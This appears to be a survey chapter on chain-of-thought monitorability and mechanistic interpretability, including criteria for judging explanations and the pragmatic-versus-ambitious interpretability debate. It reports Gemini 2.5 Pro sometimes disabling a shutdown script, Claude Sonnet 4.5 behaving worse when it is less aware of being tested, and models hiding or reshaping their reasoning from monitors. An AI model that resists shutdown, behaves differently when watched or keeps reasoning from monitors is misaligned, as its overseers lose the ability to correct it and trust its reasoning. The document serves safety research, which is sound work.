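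Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning reflects what produced its answer by asking a question twice, the second time with a hint that favours one answer. If the model switches to that answer and its reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the reasoning has left out something that changed the answer. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) cites studies from 2023 and 2025 in which biased prompts and hints changed models' answers without being mentioned in their reasoning.

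A model's written reasoning can be untrustworthy even on problems that the model can't solve without writing. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found such failures using interventions on four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. This counts against the common explanation that the model had already computed its answer and the text was a rationalisation, since the reasoning should then be trustworthy when the model needs it. A model may need to write to reach an answer and still leave out something that influenced it, just as an accountant may need paper to compare three bids but not record that one bidder is a friend.

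A chain of thought can reveal what influenced one answer and still be of little help in predicting the model's answers to related questions. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measured the two properties separately. Training models to reason more briefly mostly made their reasoning less useful for prediction, but the reasoning still mostly revealed when an intervention had influenced an answer.

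*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) treats the chain of thought as another learned representation, whose contents depend on how the model was trained. Training can therefore improve it, and the paper describes a method that made models' reasoning more informative to monitors. But a chain of thought may also stop explaining the model's answers well after further training.

Recent changes have mostly made the model's own account less informative. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), a UK AI Security Institute report, that many properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than the team had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 gives some of the figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong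 competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about 6 minutes for the models tested earlier.

Models have also become better at controlling what they write. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, Astra followed instructions to modify its reasoning in 60.9% of cases for texts of roughly a thousand tokens, compared with 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, an earlier OpenAI model. Both models were explicitly told to do this, so the figures don't show how often a model shapes its reasoning in ordinary use. The institute also found in its tests that models still struggle to keep something out of reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of words.

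OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, connects the two abilities to different parts of training. Models that are better at predicting text after their initial training also reason better without writing, and some architectural changes improve this ability too. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, and training on text from other models can both increase a model's control over what it writes. Wang and colleagues consider both abilities imperfect measures, but expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

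A model that controls its reasoning may produce a misleading text, but researchers can test that text with hints and other interventions. When Astra solves a 40-minute problem without writing anything, they have to look for the steps in its activations. So far they have had more success finding single facts there, such as the colour of a piece on an Othello board, than long arguments.

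## How to judge an explanation: accuracy, simplification and purpose

A model's written reasoning can be easy to follow and still leave out what produced the answer. A complete list of its weights leaves out nothing, but hardly anyone can learn from it. Most explanations fall somewhere between these two, so people need standards for comparing them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi begin with four conditions that an explanation has to meet to count as mechanistic interpretability at all:

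- Model-level: it concerns the network itself, rather than the software around it that picks words, searches the web or combines several networks. "The assistant got the date right because it looked it up" fails, because it explains the whole system.
- Ontic: the things it mentions exist. "The pen fell because the aether pushed it" fails, because there is no aether.
- Causal-mechanistic: it goes step by step from cause to effect, without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten" mentions only real things but gives no steps. Explanations that cite only a correlation, a purpose or a general law fail too.
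- Falsifiable: it makes predictions that could turn out wrong. "The network uses whatever cues help it" fails, because it fits every possible result.

These conditions define a field but are a poor guide to an explanation's quality. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think Vikrant Varma and colleagues' theory of grokking fails the second condition because it relies on a hypothetical "efficiency" of circuits. Yet the theory correctly predicted that networks can ungrok. A full record of a network's arithmetic on one input meets all four conditions. A strict reading of the third would also exclude the circuit explanation of how a network chooses between Mary and John, because it leaves the MLPs unexplained.

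### What a faithful explanation has to match

Ayonrinde and Jaburi want more than a valid explanation. They want explanatory faithfulness, which an explanation E has, for a network and a range of inputs, to the extent that

sᵢ ≈ xᵢ at every layer i

Here xᵢ is the network's activations at layer i and sᵢ is E's prediction of them. The account of modular addition on a circle does well by this standard, since its formulas predict both the network's answers and the activations of most MLP units.

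The definition assumes that a trained network already contains one explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers try to recover. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the ur-explanation, the ideal account of the behaviour in terms of the structures the network has learned. They defend the assumption with Hilary Putnam's argument for scientific realism, that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't roughly true. They argue that networks could hardly predict new cases so well unless their representations corresponded to something real. They then apply the same argument to researchers' explanations. It would be a strange coincidence, they argue, if an explanation that predicted the activations at every layer and held up under interventions were far from the ur-explanation.

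The first step shows only that a network tracks something real, which may not be what it was meant to detect. The wolf classifier tracked snow rather than wolves. The second step gives a reason to trust an explanation that passes hard tests, but no reason to think that only one explanation could pass them. Thousands of interpretations of a single tiny XOR network fit it equally well.

The definition does not require a unique explanation, because it compares an explanation with the activations, which are a matter of fact. Two explanations can both be faithful if each predicts the activations once someone has specified how to translate its terms into activations.

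### Explanatory virtues

To help people choose among valid explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, list explanatory virtues, properties that they think make an explanation more likely to be true. They draw on four traditions in the philosophy of science:

| Tradition | Virtue | What the explanation does |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | Accuracy | Makes the observed data probable |
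| | Precision | Makes definite predictions that rule a lot out |
| | Prior probability | Fits what people already had reason to believe |
| | Descriptiveness, power | Predicts observations one at a time |
| | Co-explanation, unification | Connects several observations |
| Thomas Kuhn | Consistency | Avoids contradicting itself |
| | Simplicity | Assumes few things, or takes few bits to state |
| | Fruitfulness | Predicts data that nobody had when they proposed it |
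| Karl Popper, David Deutsch | Falsifiability | Makes predictions that could fail |
| | Being hard to vary | Gets worse if anyone alters it slightly |
| Carl Hempel | Lawfulness | Appeals to general principles |

Some of these have formulas. For two observations, co-explanation is

log₂ [P(x₁, x₂ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E))]

Suppose an explanation gives each of two photos a 50% chance of showing snow, but implies that either both do or neither does. It gives two snowy photos a probability of 0.5, whereas independent photos would have a probability of 0.25, so its co-explanation is 1 bit. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it increases

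log₂ P(data | E) − k(E)

where k(E) is its complexity in bits. If an exception to a rule takes 20 bits to state, adding it pays only if it makes the data more than a million times as probable.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues of an explanation. A full record of a network's arithmetic is perfectly accurate but has none of these. Simpler explanations of a network are probably not always more likely to be true, though. If Freeborn is right that networks are usually patchworks, a simple account of one will often be easier to use but less likely to be true than a complicated one.

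Two kinds of simplicity can conflict in sparse autoencoders. Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of directions by its reconstruction error and by how few directions it uses at once. Suppose a dictionary of 1,024 directions needs two of them to represent some activation vector, and a dictionary of about two million needs only one. The smaller dictionary uses more directions but gives the shorter description, because picking two directions from 1,024 takes 20 bits and picking one from two million takes about 21 (ignoring how strongly each direction is active). Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer to measure description length, which they say discourages needless feature splitting and gives a principled way to choose a dictionary's size. Gauderis and colleagues also treat a shorter description as a measurable improvement. Dictionaries can also be too easy to vary, because some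 directions improve the reconstruction but hardly affect what the network does, so researchers could change them with little consequence.

Simplicity and accuracy can both favour the worse explanation of a circuit. The smaller circuit for the Mary and John task, which leaves out the backup and negative heads, is simpler than the full one, and its average score is closer to the model's. But when the name movers are removed, nothing in the smaller circuit copies the right name to the output, whereas the real model performs almost as well as before. The full circuit is therefore more fruitful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also find circuit research weak on unification and lawfulness, because it mostly explains one task at a time.

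They see more promise in compact proofs, a method that Jaburi has worked on. Researchers use an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. Running the network that adds modulo 113 on every pair of inputs gives its exact accuracy, but this takes a lot of computation and requires no insight into how the network works. A good explanation allows a shorter proof whose bound is still close to the true accuracy. Nobody yet knows how to get useful bounds this way for large models.

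### Explanations that are false in places

Physicists assume frictionless planes and biologists assume infinite populations, knowing that neither exists. The philosopher Angela Potochnik argues that scientists keep such idealisations because they highlight the causal patterns people care about, and that science aims more at understanding than at truth.

In 2022, Will Fleisher applied this idea to AI. Critics had objected that a simple model fitted to a complicated one only rationalises its outputs, because the two work in completely different ways. Fleisher replied that idealised models in science also misrepresent their subject and still help people understand it. On this view, the linear models that highlighted snow in the wolf photos can explain the classifier's labels, although they would probably fail the ontic condition. As with infinitely wide networks, the explanation succeeds only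 if the model's false parts don't affect the answer to the question, and researchers need further tests to check this.

Other philosophers emphasise the audience. Andrés Páez argued in 2019 that explanations of AI should aim to help the people who need them understand it, and that an approximate model may do this where an exact one can't. Rune Nyrup and Diana Robinson define explainability relative to an audience and a purpose. Their case study is a system that predicts whether patients with disorders of consciousness will recover. A doctor checking such a prediction against a brain scan and a relative deciding about treatment may need different explanations.

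Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on the concepts people start with and on what they want to do. They cite Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that one must also choose how to measure precision.

The hand-built network for the pairs task shows why both choices matter. Call the difference between the two codes in a pair its gap, and let D be the larger gap and d the smaller. The network's formulas then reduce to

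y = ReLU(0.01D − 1.99d)

which is positive exactly when D is more than 199 times d. We can therefore describe the same network in two ways:

| Description | Length | Errors, codes 0 to 199 | Errors, codes 0 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output "different" when exactly one pair matches | 7 words | None | 0.48% of inputs |
| Output "different" when one gap is more than 199 times the other | 12 words, plus a definition of "gap" | None | None |

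The 0.48% figure is for whole-number codes drawn at random. It makes the short description look excellent, but the network seldom answers "different" on such inputs, and when it does, the short description fails to predict that answer 71% of the time.

Someone who only uses codes up to 199 should prefer the short description, which is exact in that range and easier to relate to the task. An engineer who must know when the network will go wrong needs the longer one, especially if an attacker can choose the inputs. The list of the network's 24 non-zero weights helps neither of them, since it predicts no better than the 12-word rule.

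### Full understanding or practical results

Researchers who study large models disagree about how much precision to aim for. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. It now chooses problems relevant to the safety of future AI and measures progress with proxy tasks, which are practical tests that stand in for a goal nobody can test yet. In one such task, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to discover it.

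The team's main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its usual tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team then subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. That direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. (The direction might itself have carried something that encourages bad behaviour, though the DeepMind team doubts it.)

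The DeepMind researchers say they were disappointed by progress towards full understanding. Sparse autoencoders still leave errors that show no sign of disappearing, backup components make the results of interventions hard to interpret, and most methods work poorly on models that reason at length and act as agents. The team had also spent much of 2024 improving scores for reconstruction and sparsity without learning how useful the improvements were. In a practical test, its prediction that classifiers built on sparse autoencoders would do better on unfamiliar data was mostly false. The team's impression is that networks have some legible structure plus a long tail of messy heuristics, and that research has made little progress on the heuristics.

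In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) likewise recommends tests tied to concrete safety goals. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

Leo Gao of OpenAI disagreed in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published a few days after the DeepMind post. Gao compares full understanding to a debugger, which lets a programmer see what a program is doing instead of guessing from a few printed messages. Full understanding should help most when different hypotheses about a model, such as whether it is scheming, predict the same behaviour. Gao also expects future AI to look very different from today's models. People who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working.

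As evidence of progress, Gao cites circuits in specially trained sparse models that use only about half a dozen units and attention channels each, for tasks roughly as complex as choosing between Mary and John. The older circuit for that choice has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in total. Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because researchers trained the new models to be interpretable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests that such models could bring the two programmes together, but the DeepMind team sees no sign that they will become cheap enough at the scale of the leading models. Gao also concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests and that full understanding may be impossible.

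A reader who commented on Gao's post argued that nobody could hold all the detail of a large model in their head, and that a person would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else in the model to answer even one question with certainty.

The practical programme has critics too. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would pass the task but fail at the real goal. The DeepMind team itself gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model openly admits to lying. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that the focus on practical scores displaces work aimed at understanding, because methods that look inside a model take more resources but have to compete with less demanding methods that don't. The methods that score best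 survive, even if nobody learns how the model works.

How much this matters depends on the question. Subtracting one direction was enough to show that Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse when it was less aware of being tested. It did not reveal how the model recognises tests, which would help to predict whether the same method will work on later models. In another case, the DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. They read its chain of thought, guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and stated in the prompt that shutdown did. After that it always complied. This was quicker than studying the activations would have been, but it depends on the model's reasoning being readable and honest, and models' reasoning is getting harder to monitor. That trend strengthens Gao's case for work that may take years to produce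 useful results.

### Whether people can understand what networks learn

According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a central belief of mechanistic interpretability is that networks have a mechanistic description people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this belief into their Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong version holds that if a system has learned to explain part of the world, and its explanatory complexity doesn't exceed some level, people can understand everything important to its behaviour. The weak version holds only that they can understand most of it. Both versions would be false if networks depended heavily on alien concepts, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's term for concepts that no amount of effort or translation could make intelligible to a person.

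They don't argue that the principle is true, only that interpretability can't succeed unless it is. That is a reason to investigate the principle but not to believe it. They do suggest where an argument might come from. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory, and David Deutsch has proposed that people are universal explainers in a similar way. If he is right, people with notes, tools and patience might be able to grasp whatever an AI has grasped.

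Some evidence suggests that people can learn unfamiliar concepts from networks. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and showed examples of them to four leading grandmasters, who then did better on similar positions. People who remember some trigonometry can also follow the explanation that a network adds numbers by rotating around a circle, though few would have guessed it. If capable networks converge on the same concepts, and people share those concepts, networks might become easier to explain as they improve, but researchers still dispute how far networks converge.

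The comparison with computers is weaker than it looks, because a person with a pencil can run any program, including a network's arithmetic, without understanding it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore ask for short explanations, whose length grows more slowly than the number of weights and doesn't depend on the number of inputs. Knowledge of trigonometry can meet that requirement, but knowledge that consists of countless separate facts, like what people know about balloons, may not, even if each fact is easy to understand. Also, the successes so far come from chess and arithmetic, where people already had well-developed concepts to build on.

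Nobody can test the strong version until someone defines the levels of complexity it refers to. The weak version depends on how one measures "most". An explanation that covers nearly all of a model's behaviour can still omit the rare cases that a safety inspector is looking for, as the seven-word rule for the pairs network does.
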